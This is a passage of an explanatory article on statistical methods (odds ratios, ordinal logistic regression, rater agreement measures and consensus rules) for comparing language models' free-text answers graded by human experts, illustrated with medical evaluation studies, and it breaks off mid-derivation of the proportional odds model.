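# Ordinal Logistic Regression and Graded Quality Ratings for Comparing Free-Text Answers from Language Models

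## Grades, odds and the data a comparison starts from

Ordinal logistic regression is a statistical method for outcomes that fall into ordered levels, such as poor, moderate, good and excellent. Researchers use it to compare language models, or products built on them, when people have graded the free-text answers on such a scale. Its main result is an odds ratio, and published comparisons often summarize their findings with it, for example by reporting that the odds of a better grade were 3 times as high for one system as for another. How much a reader can conclude from that ratio depends on who graded the answers and under what conditions, on the assumptions that reduce several levels to one ratio, and on how the analysis treats grades that share a question or a rater.

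### The task and its scale

When two systems answer the same multiple-choice questions, a computer can compare them by counting the correct answers. Open answers are harder to score. One may be right in substance but leave out a warning, while another is thorough but gets one detail wrong. An answer key can't be used to decide which is better, so people read the answers and grade them.

In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026) put 26 questions from a German guideline on when to replace an arthritic hip to five language models. Three orthopaedic surgeons graded the 130 answers for accuracy. Each question had a guideline recommendation as its reference, but the surgeons still had to judge how far a free-text answer departed from it. They used four grades, each with a written description. A poor answer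 has major errors that could mislead a clinician or lead to harm. A moderate answer is unlikely to do harm but needs clarifying before anyone relies on it. A good answer has only minor inaccuracies, and an excellent one is fully accurate.

Grades like these are ordinal data, meaning that the levels have an order but the distances between them are unknown. Moving from poor to moderate removes a possible danger to a patient, while moving from good to excellent removes a small slip. Coding the levels as 1, 2, 3 and 4 treats both steps as equal, which nothing in the descriptions supports. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026), a review of how researchers in human-computer interaction analyse ordinal data, points out that the labels 1 to 5 could be replaced with A to E, or with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without any loss of information.

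That kind of relabelling can change which system has the higher average, even when the grades stay the same. Suppose system A earns two goods while system B earns a moderate and an excellent. With the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, both systems average 3. With 1, 2, 7, 16, system B leads by 9 to 7, and with 1, 5, 7, 8, system A leads by 7 to 6.5. Researchers disagree about how much harm averaging does in practice.

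It also matters whether the outcome is a single graded item, which is the usual case for ordinal logistic regression, or a total over several. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated each answer on eight five-point items, including reliability, relevance, clarity and length. A total over eight such items can run from 8 to 40 and looks much more like an ordinary measurement than a single grade does. Rensis Likert, after whom such scales are named, recommended adding or averaging the items. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers still argue over whether such totals count as true numerical measurements, but they largely agree that a single item does not. One drawback of a total is that a clear but unreliable answer can score the same as a reliable but muddled one.

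### One row per grade

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each grade. In this invented example two raters grade two systems on two questions:

| Question | System | Rater | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Rater 1 | good |
| 1 | A | Rater 2 | excellent |
| 1 | B | Rater 1 | moderate |
| 1 | B | Rater 2 | good |
| 2 | A | Rater 1 | moderate |
| 2 | A | Rater 2 | moderate |
| 2 | B | Rater 1 | poor |
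| 2 | B | Rater 2 | moderate |

System A does better than system B here, but grades also vary by question and rater. Both raters gave lower grades on question 2, and Rater 2 was the more generous of the two. With the question and rater columns, an analyst can separate these influences from the difference between the systems. This can't be done from a spreadsheet that keeps only each system's average.

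Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people grade ten systems on 62 questions, which makes a table of 29,140 rows. These grades are not statistically independent. Each rater supplied 620 of the rows, so one severe rater lowers 620 grades at once, and each question accounts for 470. They call the assessments "independent", which may be right if it means that the raters did not confer, but they also estimate that the question explains about 14% of the variation in the grades and the rater about 9%.

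In some studies, the raters settle on one consensus grade for each answer, so the data have no rater column. Alalman and colleagues recorded only the grade their three surgeons agreed on, so their table has 130 rows instead of the 390 that separate grades would have given, and nobody can work out how often the surgeons differed.

### Blinding and the order of answers

Blinding means hiding from raters which system wrote each answer, so that their opinion of the source doesn't affect the grade. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, measured how strong that effect can be. They showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, and varied only what the participants read about the author. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, the flawed comments averaged 3.35 when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named an AI and 2.40 when there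 was no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label, so the label mattered mainly for flawed reasoning, which is what a comparison most needs its raters to notice.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice as somewhat more reliable and more empathic when they believed a human had written it, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but no easier to understand. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports no reliable effect of such labels on ratings of short fiction. Ben Shitrit and colleagues found the same median rating, 4 out of 5, whether or not physicians knew the source. This is weak evidence about blinding because the physicians questioned the systems themselves in the open stage, but in the blinded stage they graded answers to different questions that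 researchers had prepared.

These experiments concern how much raters know about human and AI authorship. None tests how seeing one AI company's name rather than another's affects ratings, so the size of that bias is a guess. Blinding raters takes little effort, and the results of Nahar and colleagues seem reason enough to do it.

Evaluators may recognize a system by its layout, length and stock phrases even when its name is hidden. Alalman and colleagues removed formatting that could identify a system and gave each answer a random code, but they did not check whether the surgeons could still guess the source. *AI in the Hot Seat* compared seven systems with five physicians, and a cardiologist removed disclaimers and chatty filler from the systems' answers to match the physicians' style. The investigators then told the 30 evaluators that all twelve sets of answers came from trainee doctors.

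The order of items also affects ratings, because raters adjust their standards as they go. In the experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers rated five items, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, while the strongest scored somewhat higher. Workers seem to have kept to the middle of the scale at first, in case something more extreme was still to come. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after a run of highly subjective texts, the next ones got lower subjectivity scores than they might otherwise have had.

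If system A always came first, order effects would look like a difference in quality. Randomizing the order spreads these effects over both systems but does not remove them, and it can add to the disagreement between raters who saw different sequences. The grading software used in *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, a study of answers about heart disease, hid the systems' names and chose a new random order for each combination of question and rater.

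### Probability, odds and the odds ratio

Suppose now that each system has 100 grades, and count how many are good or excellent.

| | Good or excellent | Poor or moderate | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 75/25 = 3 |
| System B | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 60/40 = 1.5 |

The probability of an event is the number of cases where it happens divided by the total number of cases, while its odds are the number of cases where it happens divided by the number where it does not. A fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, but odds of 1, as *What's the Risk* explains. The odds ratio is the odds for one system divided by the odds for the other, here 3 / 1.5 = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two systems have the same odds.

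An odds ratio of 2 does not mean that system A is twice as likely to earn a good grade. Its probability is 0.75 against 0.60, which is 1.25 times as high. It could not be twice as high, since twice 0.60 is more than 1. What the same odds ratio amounts to depends on where system B starts:

| Probability for system B | Probability for system A, if the odds ratio is 2 | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
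| 5% | 9.5% | 1.90 |
| 20% | 33% | 1.67 |
| 60% | 75% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.05 |

The odds ratio and the probability ratio are close only for rare events. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, put the limit at an incidence of roughly 10%. In their example, 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on placebo, which gives an odds ratio of 2.43 and a probability ratio of 1.21. Good grades are usually common, so in most comparisons of systems the odds ratio makes the gap look larger than the probabilities do.

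Even when an odds ratio is worded carefully, readers may mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a trial of subsidised malaria tests in which the odds ratio was 2.7 and the probability ratio 1.45. The paper warns that journalists and other readers tend to hear "2.7 times the odds" as "2.7 times as likely". The simplest protection is to print each group's percentage next to the odds ratio.

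Statisticians accept this awkwardness partly because reversing the outcome inverts the odds ratio. If we count the poor and moderate grades instead, the odds are 1/3 for system A and 2/3 for system B, so the odds ratio is 1/2, the inverse of 2. Probability ratios lack this symmetry. System A is 1.25 times as likely as system B to earn a good grade, but 0.625 times as likely to earn a poor or moderate one, and the inverse of 1.25 is 0.8. Odds also have no upper limit, so any starting odds can double.

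### Logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome

Ordinary, or binary, logistic regression handles outcomes with two values, such as "good or better" and "worse than good". It sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a sum of terms. With p for the probability of a good grade, and x equal to 1 for system A and 0 for system B, the regression model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x

Fitting the regression means finding the values of a and b that make the observed grades most probable. For the invented counts, a is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and b is log 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio of 2. With a single comparison, the regression gives the same odds ratio as simple division. It becomes useful when the equation includes more terms, such as one for the topic of the question, because b then describes the difference between the systems with topic held fixed.

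Binary regression requires splitting the grading scale in two, which discards information. If the outcome is "good or better", a dangerous answer counts the same as one that merely needs clarifying. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems made of several components, matches the regression model to the type of scale. It uses binary logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, linear regression for numerical measurements, and cumulative regression for ordered grades. The cumulative model keeps all the levels and still yields an odds ratio.

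### How sure the number is

Another 100 answers from each system would give slightly different counts, so an odds ratio needs a statement of its uncertainty, usually a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the invented counts, the interval runs from 1.09 to 3.66, so the data are compatible with both a difference that hardly matters and a large one. The calculation treats the 200 grades as independent, and the interval can be badly off if they come from only a few questions or raters.

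A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from "no difference" as the observed one if the systems were equally good. Here it is about 0.02. A p-value is not the probability that the systems are equally good, and a high one does not show that they are. Ben Shitrit and colleagues report a p-value of 0.90 for blinded against open grading, which means they found no sign of a difference, though there could still have been one.

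A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior assumption about plausible values and updates it with the data. It gives a credible interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability if the prior and the regression model are acceptable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a task similar to grading answers. Eight people graded, from 1 to 5, how well short names fitted lists of related words, without knowing whether a language model or a person had written each name. The odds of a higher grade were 2.38 times as high for the language model's names, with a 95% credible interval from 1.23 to 4.01. Of the grades for the language model's names, 79% were 4 or 5, compared with 63% for the names that people wrote, so the model's names were about 1.25 times as likely to get one of the top two grades.

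## How raters grade answers and settle disagreements

### Building the scale

To build a grading scale, researchers choose the number of levels and describe each one. Recent comparisons use three to ten levels. Extra levels help only if raters can tell neighbouring ones apart. Bulla, Scocco and colleagues (2025) used ten levels for accuracy in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, but properly described only the odd-numbered ones. For example, level 7 is "good" and level 8 is "slightly better than 7". Two raters can therefore agree that an answer is good but give it different grades.

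The wording of a scale also determines what its grades measure. In *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model* (Faneli, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), specialists graded answers to patients' questions about glaucoma, an eye disease. An answer is poor if its inaccuracies could seriously mislead or harm a patient, borderline if it may contain errors but they are unlikely to do so, and good if it has no errors. This puts accuracy and harm on one scale. *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* (Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues, 2026) instead defines four grades by how much clarification an answer about curvature of the spine would need. An accurate answer that leaves something out may need as much clarification as an inaccurate one. The scale runs from 1 (excellent) to 4 (unsatisfactory), so a higher number means a worse answer.

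Raters can grade such qualities separately if each has its own scale. Alalman and colleagues had their surgeons grade each answer's comprehensiveness on five levels, in addition to its accuracy. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) used eleven five-level scales in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. These included separate scales for the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm, the omission of critical information and the inclusion of unnecessary information. More scales mean more work for the raters, who may also carry a general impression of an answer from one scale to the next.

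A checklist makes grades depend less on the rater's overall impression. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) asked systems for three possible diagnoses of each patient. Each diagnosis could earn 1 point for being plausible, 2 for supporting findings, 2 for opposing findings and 2 for the right further tests. The final diagnosis was worth 2 points and the decision on hospital admission 1, for a maximum total of 24. Much of the judgment goes into listing the acceptable answers for each patient. Two physicians wrote these lists and a third checked them.

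### Training raters

Training is meant to give raters the same understanding of the levels. School testing has formal training procedures. According to Buros' *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment*, an audit of a school essay test in Florida, scorers trained for three days and then had to pass a test on essays that experienced scorers had already graded. Raters in comparisons of language models usually get much less training. The six family physicians in the study by Mwaniki and colleagues went through the scales together and discussed unclear ratings before the main round. Vu-Han and colleagues held no calibration session.

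Agreement often rises sharply during training, but some of that rise can be an artefact. In *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group conversations about chess puzzles, twelve annotators matched the reference labels 65% of the time at first and 92% after revising their work. They had seen the reference labels before revising, so the paper warns against reading the 92% as independent agreement.

New material gives a fairer test of whether discussion improves agreement. For *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical trials and at first agreed poorly. Clearer instructions helped, but substantial disagreements remained until the evaluators discussed the documents on which they differed most. They then agreed better on 15 documents they annotated independently after the discussion than on the whole set of 75. Ahmadi, in *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2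 Speaking Performance*, similarly found that discussion helped five raters of spoken English apply the criteria and work faster and more confidently. Both results support discussing practice answers before grading begins, which keeps the grades independent.

### What shifts a grade besides quality

Longer answers sometimes get better grades. In the retina study, the correlation between word count and grade was 0.36 for accuracy and 0.54 for completeness, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The accuracy correlation came mainly from the human specialists, whose answers had a median of 47 words. Within each AI system, it was between 0.04 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* found a similar pattern in readers' satisfaction. Satisfaction rose with length for clinicians' replies,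 which averaged 254 characters, but not detectably for AI replies, which averaged 1,471.

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports a weak negative correlation between answer length and grades for quality and completeness, but no relationship for accuracy or safety. Its three systems averaged 294 to 462 words. One plausible explanation for the results of all three studies is that extra length helps only until an answer is long enough to cover the question. None of the studies lengthened an answer while keeping its content the same, so we can't tell whether raters favoured length itself or fairly rewarded the additional content. The same uncertainty applies to the hip study, where the system with the longest answers had the highest mean accuracy and the one with the shortest answers had the lowest.

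Author labels also affect ratings of translations, which in *Human or machine?* averaged 12.35 out of 15 when labelled as an AI's work and 13.67 when labelled as a human's. Blinded raters often work out the source anyway. In the retina study, they correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written the answer 83% of the time. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, and its three evaluators also reliably recognised the chatbot.

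Raters' guesses about who wrote an answer can also be associated with their grades, even when the guesses are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians identified whether psychological advice came from an expert or an AI about as often as chance, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. This belief may have biased their ratings, or they may have attributed the better advice to experts. It would help to ask raters for their guess after each grade, as Bulla and colleagues did. Like the label experiments, these studies compared humans with AI, not one AI system with another.

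### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same grade. Its weakness is that raters who use one grade most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower than that.

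Correcting for chance can push kappa below zero when nearly all grades are the same, even if the raters usually agree. Suppose two raters grade 100 answers from 1 to 5. Both give 88 of them a 5. On the other 12, one rater gives a 5 and the other a 4, and each rater gives the 4 six times. They agree on 88% of the answers and never differ by more than one level. Each rater has given 94 fives and 6 fours, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about −0.06.

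The arithmetic is correct, but "worse than chance" is a misleading description of these raters. They agree that nearly all the answers are excellent but disagree about which few are slightly less good, and kappa measures only the second kind of agreement. This ceiling effect matters for language models because strong systems often earn top grades on most questions.

The same thing happens when most grades fall at the bottom of a scale. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five language models were correct. Average agreement between pairs of physicians was 84%, and average kappa was 0.61. The gap between the two figures was largest for the two systems with the fewest correct answers (14% and 17%). The paper also reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement to what it would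 be if raters used every grade equally often. With two grades that value is one half, so the formula reduces to twice the observed agreement minus 1, which gives 0.68 for the physicians. It would give 0.76 for the two raters above if we counted only the two grades they used. An adjusted kappa therefore avoids the paradox, but it also counts in the raters' favor any agreement that a shared habit of giving top grades would produce.

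Another limitation of ordinary kappa is that it treats a one-level gap between ordered grades the same as a three-level gap. Weighted kappa counts large gaps more heavily, usually by the square of the distance, so a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap. It equals 1 minus the observed weighted disagreement divided by the weighted disagreement expected by chance. In an invented example, two pairs of raters grade 100 answers on a three-level scale, and every rater gives 30 low, 40 middle and 30 high grades.

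| | Same grade | One level apart | Two levels apart | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 72 | 28 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Pair B | 72 | 0 | 28 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

By chance, 48% of the answers would be rated one level apart and 18% two levels apart, for a weighted disagreement of 0.48 + 4 × 0.18 = 1.20. Pair A's weighted disagreement is 0.28 and pair B's is 4 × 0.28 = 1.12. Both pairs disagree on 28% of the answers, and only the weighted figure shows that pair B's raters gave those answers opposite ratings.

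Weighted kappa can also be high when exact agreement is modest. The two physicians who graded answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, gave the same grade 62.5% of the time and were within one level 93.8% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, which requires grades that vary from answer to answer and raters who broadly agree on the order. The raters who agreed on 88% had a far lower kappa of −0.06, and weighting does not change it because all their disagreements are one level wide.

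The intraclass correlation, or ICC, approaches the question through variation. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

This version measures absolute agreement, so a rater who is always one level stricter than the others lowers the ICC. Some versions leave out the variance between raters, so consistent strictness doesn't lower them. Papers may report the ICC for a single rater or for the average of several, and the average is always more reliable if raters agree at all. Since the variance between answers is in the numerator, even careful raters will have a low ICC if all the answers are about equally good.

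Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, like weighted kappa, but it works with any number of raters and with missing grades. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. In the German study, the same physicians agreed well on whether an answer was correct (alpha 0.60) but poorly on how difficult the question was (alpha 0.21). The ceiling effect also lowers alpha and the ICC, which are both about −0.06 for the two raters with 88% agreement.

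An average can also hide one unreliable rater. Eight clinicians in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* sorted 30 patients into three risk classes, and the weighted kappa between each clinician and the reference classification ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. It therefore helps to publish a figure for each rater, along with the percentage agreement and a table of how often each grade occurred.

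### Four studies and their rules

When raters disagree, researchers can keep all the grades or settle on a consensus grade. Four comparisons from 2026 show how much practice varies. Three are the glaucoma study, the scoliosis study and the study with the 24-point checklist, which compared systems in English and Polish. In the fourth, *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues, 2026), clinicians graded answers to questions about emergency care.

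| Study | Answers | Raters | Treatment of disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faneli and colleagues (glaucoma) | 70: 35 questions, 2 systems | 3 | Majority vote, or the lowest grade if all three differ | Fleiss' kappa 0.28 |
| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues (English and Polish) | 360: 30 cases, 2 languages, 6 systems | 2 | Mean of the two, or a third rater's score for the 18 largest gaps | ICC 0.972 |
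| Vu-Han and colleagues (scoliosis) | 20: 10 questions, 2 systems | 6 | No reconciliation; median per answer | ICC 0.04 |
| Gerhardinger and colleagues (emergency care) | 45: 15 questions, 3 systems | 8 | Percentages of all grades | ICC −0.18 to 0.05 |

The three glaucoma specialists graded independently and did not know which system had written an answer. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters but counts a one-grade disagreement the same as a two-grade one, so 0.28 may understate how close the specialists' grades were. After the vote, ChatGPT had 26 good, 7 borderline and 2 poor answers, compared with 20, 11 and 4 for a small language model with access to ophthalmology texts. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.38).

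The rule for three-way splits is severe, because an answer that gets one poor, one borderline and one good becomes poor. The study also added up the three grades, scored 1 to 3, and the same answer gets a total of 6 points, as many as an answer that all three specialists call borderline. The paper reports "partial agreement" of 94.3%. If that means that at least two specialists agreed, about four of the 70 answers were three-way splits, and they would account for most of the six poor grades in the study.

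The published figures are too inconsistent for a firm check. The paper lists 105 individual grades for each system, but these appear to be the consensus grades multiplied by three, since each count is exactly three times the consensus count. ChatGPT's listed grades add up to 282 points, while the paper reports a total of 277. The abstract also swaps the two mean scores, which the results and tables give as 7.9 out of 9 for ChatGPT and 7.4 for the small model.

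In the English-Polish study, the two physicians differed on the totals for 125 of the 360 answers, mostly by 1 or 2 points. A third physician scored only the 18 answers (5%) with the largest gaps, which ranged from 3 to 8 points. That score replaced the mean of the first two, so the final scores for these answers depend on one person's judgment. This probably mattered little because there were so few of them. The very high ICC is consistent with a checklist that leaves less room for interpretation. It also reflects large differences between the systems, since GPT-5 averaged about 19 points and Bielik, a Polish language model, about 11. For the final diagnosis alone, graded from 0 to 2, weighted kappa was 0.93.

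The six surgeons in the scoliosis study knew which version of ChatGPT they were grading. Their ICC of 0.04 is for a single rater. Averaging over six raters raises it to 6 × 0.04 / (1 + 5 × 0.04) = 0.20, which is still very low. Vu-Han and colleagues suggest that either the scale was too open to interpretation or surgeons really disagree about what makes an adequate explanation for patients. The answers may also have varied too little in quality for raters to agree on which were better, since median grades lay between 2 and 3 on the four-level scale. The study detected no difference between the two versions (p = 0.59), and Vu-Han and colleagues rightly do not call them equivalent.

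The emergency-care ICCs require even more caution. Eight blinded raters graded each answer on a four-level scale, but the paper reports no ICC for those grades. Its ICCs come from a separate task, in which the raters judged all three answers to a question together, on five levels. They were 0.021 for completeness, −0.175 for empathy, −0.180 for clarity and 0.054 for length. Because every judgment covered one answer from each system, these ICCs can't show whether the raters agreed about the systems. The negative values are also below the minimum for a single-rating ICC with eight raters, which is roughly −0.15. The reported ICCs are probably for the average of all eight raters, which would put the single-rater values closer to zero.

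### What "keep the lower grade" does

Random disagreement between raters makes a difference between systems harder to detect, but it does not favour either system. A rule for settling disagreements can favour one system if it always moves grades in the same direction. In the study by Mwaniki and colleagues, for example, the physicians kept the lower grade when two grades were one level apart and discussed larger gaps.

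Suppose each of two raters independently gives an answer a 3, 4 or 5 with probability 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the average grade is 4. If their grades differ by one level, the raters keep the lower grade, and if their grades differ by two levels, they settle on 4.

| Two grades | Probability | Consensus grade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.08 | 4 |
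| 4 and 5 | 0.24 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.04 | 5 |

The consensus grade is 3 with probability 0.28, 4 with probability 0.68 and 5 with probability 0.04, so its mean is 3.76. When raters give adjacent grades, the consensus is half a point lower than their average. This happens 48% of the time, which accounts for the entire 0.24-point drop in the mean compared with averaging. The consensus rule therefore lowers a system's mean grade more when raters disagree more about its answers.

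Another system's individual grades have the same mix, 20% threes, 60% fours and 20% fives, but its raters always agree, so its consensus grades keep that mix. The odds of a 4 or better are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for this undisputed system and 0.72/0.28 = 2.57 for the disputed one, an odds ratio of 1.56. The odds of a 5 are 0.25 and 0.042, an odds ratio of 6. The rule alone produces both ratios, and it makes the gap look much larger at the top of the scale than in the middle.

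The rule in the glaucoma study has a milder effect. With three raters and the same probabilities, all three grades differ 14.4% of the time, and recording the lowest in those cases reduces the mean from 4 to 3.86. Taking the middle grade would keep it at 4. Averaging doesn't shift the mean either, but it produces half-grades such as 3.5 that the scale doesn't describe.

Favoring the lower grade can make sense, for example when one physician correctly gives a lower grade for a dangerous error that the other missed. But under this rule, the consensus grade reflects both the answer's quality and the raters' disagreement, so readers need to know how often the rule applied to each system.

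### The case for discussion

Discussion can let a rater who has noticed an error point it out, which no voting rule can do. Some of the best evidence comes from medical images. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes, first independently and then in discussion until they agreed. The majority vote of the independent grades had missed 11.9% of the cases that the specialists finally called moderate or worse, and individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%.

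Discussion also revealed that some specialists had been using a different rule for swelling at the centre of the retina, and it led the three to agree on more precise boundaries between the levels. However, the 11.9% figure is based on treating the grade reached after discussion as correct, and a different panel might have reached other conclusions.

Whether discussion can resolve a disagreement seems to depend on its cause. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three annotators graded how demanding test questions were and discussed every case where their grades differed by two or more points. They traced some gaps to misread terms, some to missing knowledge and some to ratings that nobody could explain afterwards, which may have come from tiredness. Correcting these slips improves the data. The annotators also found cultural differences,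 which are harder to call mistakes.

If discussion brings raters closer to the truth, separate groups that discuss their ratings should also agree more with each other. *EditScore* (2025) reports this for rankings of AI-edited images. Pairs of annotators who talked while they worked agreed with other pairs more often than single annotators agreed with one another. The gain was about 12% on whether the edit had left the rest of the image intact. Part of that gain may come simply from having two people look at each image.

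However, *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises several experiments in which different panels discussed the same grant applications. Agreement rose within each panel, but agreement between panels did not improve and often fell. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, although reviewers in its own data agreed closely both before and after discussion.

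The difference may depend on what people are discussing. Anyone can see a stray change in an image once someone points it out, but the merit of a research proposal can't be settled that way. Free-text answers raise both kinds of question. Discussion should help raters decide whether a dose is correct, but when they disagree about whether the tone is suitable, it may only produce a compromise particular to that group.

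### The case for keeping every grade

High agreement after discussion is weak evidence of reliability, since the raters have been trying to agree. The independent grades also contain information that a consensus grade discards. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two AI responses before choosing the better one. Those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators. This suggests that some disagreements occur when the two responses are close in quality, which a single consensus verdict would hide.

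Discussion can also give some raters more influence than others. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this at an artificial intelligence conference in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*. They randomly assigned papers to discussions where reviewers either could or could not see each other's names. When names were visible, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's initial score for 50% of papers and to a junior reviewer's for 25%. When names were hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. The difference is modest (p = 0.04), and some of the senior reviewers' influence may not have come through the discussion, because an official who was not one of the reviewers made the final decision and knew their names in both conditions.

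Who speaks first seems to matter less. Stelmakh and colleagues asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion of 1,544 papers, and found no evidence that the outcome depended on who went first.

Discussion may also lower the grades of answers that raters disagree about, much as the rule of keeping the lower grade does. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers saw made-up scores from fictitious colleagues. Reviewers lowered their initially high scores 64% of the time but raised their initially low ones only 24% of the time. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared majority votes with the verdicts that groups of three reached by discussion. The two mostly matched, but a lone dissenter had more influence when their rating was lower than the others' than when it was higher.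 Perhaps low graders more often have a specific fault to point to.

Researchers can get most of both benefits by recording independent grades before any discussion and publishing them beside the consensus grades. Krause and colleagues could measure what discussion changed only because they had kept both sets of grades, which Alalman and colleagues had not. Other researchers skip the consensus grade. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, three clinicians rated 288 answers, and the analysts compared the sources with a mixed model.

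### Estimating a consensus grade from the data

Statistical aggregation produces a consensus grade without a meeting. Most methods descend from one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out in a form suited to language models as raters. It assumes that each answer has a true grade that nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that rater is to give each grade for each true grade. The calculation can begin with majority votes as provisional true grades and then alternates between two steps:

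1. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix from the current guesses about the true grades.
2. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible true grade for every answer.

It stops when the estimates no longer change. The second step uses each rater's habits to weigh a disagreement. For example, suppose an answer is equally likely to be truly good or truly moderate. Rater 1 is generous and says "good" for 90% of good answers and 50% of moderate ones. Rater 2 is strict and says "good" for 70% of good answers and 10% of moderate ones. Both say "moderate" for the rest. If Rater 1 says "good" and Rater 2 says "moderate", the weight for good is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the weight for moderate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the probability that the answer is good is 0.27/0.72, or 37.5%. If the raters swap verdicts, the probability is 58%. It is higher because a "good" from the strict rater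 is stronger evidence, whereas a simple vote would count both raters equally.

The method needs a lot of data. On a four-level scale, each rater's matrix has twelve separate probabilities, and the row for poor answers may be estimated from only a handful of cases. The method also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If they all overrate long answers, their agreement looks like accuracy. Later versions, which *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) lists briefly, add terms for item difficulty and rater quality.

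Ordered grades are a further problem for the method because it treats the levels as separate classes. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to combine ratings from language models, proves that this leaves an error if the underlying quality is continuous. The estimates converge to the best approximation that a set of classes can give, so collecting more ratings does not remove the error. Ordinal regression instead assumes a continuous latent quality, and with a term for each rater it can adjust for strictness while keeping every grade.

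## How ordinal logistic regression turns grades into an odds ratio

### From latent quality to grades

Peter McCullagh described the standard regression model for ordered grades, known as the cumulative logit model or the proportional odds model, in 1980. It assumes that every answer has a latent quality, an unobserved position on a continuous scale, and that thresholds divide this scale into grades. Four grades require three thresholds, t1, t2 and t3. An answer is poor if its latent quality is at or below t1, moderate between t1 and t2, good between t2 and t3, and excellent above t3.

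Answers from one system vary in quality. For system B, let latent quality be e, a random quantity centred on zero. For system A, let it be b + e. System A's answers then vary just as much as system B's, but the whole distribution sits higher by a shift b, or lower if b is negative. The thresholds are the same for both systems, because the same raters apply the same scale. Agresti (2013), in *Modeling Ordinal Categorical Data*, derives the regression model from this picture in a few steps:

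1. An answer gets grade k or lower when its latent quality is at or below threshold k.
2. For system A, this means that b + e is at or below threshold k, or that e is at or below threshold k minus b.
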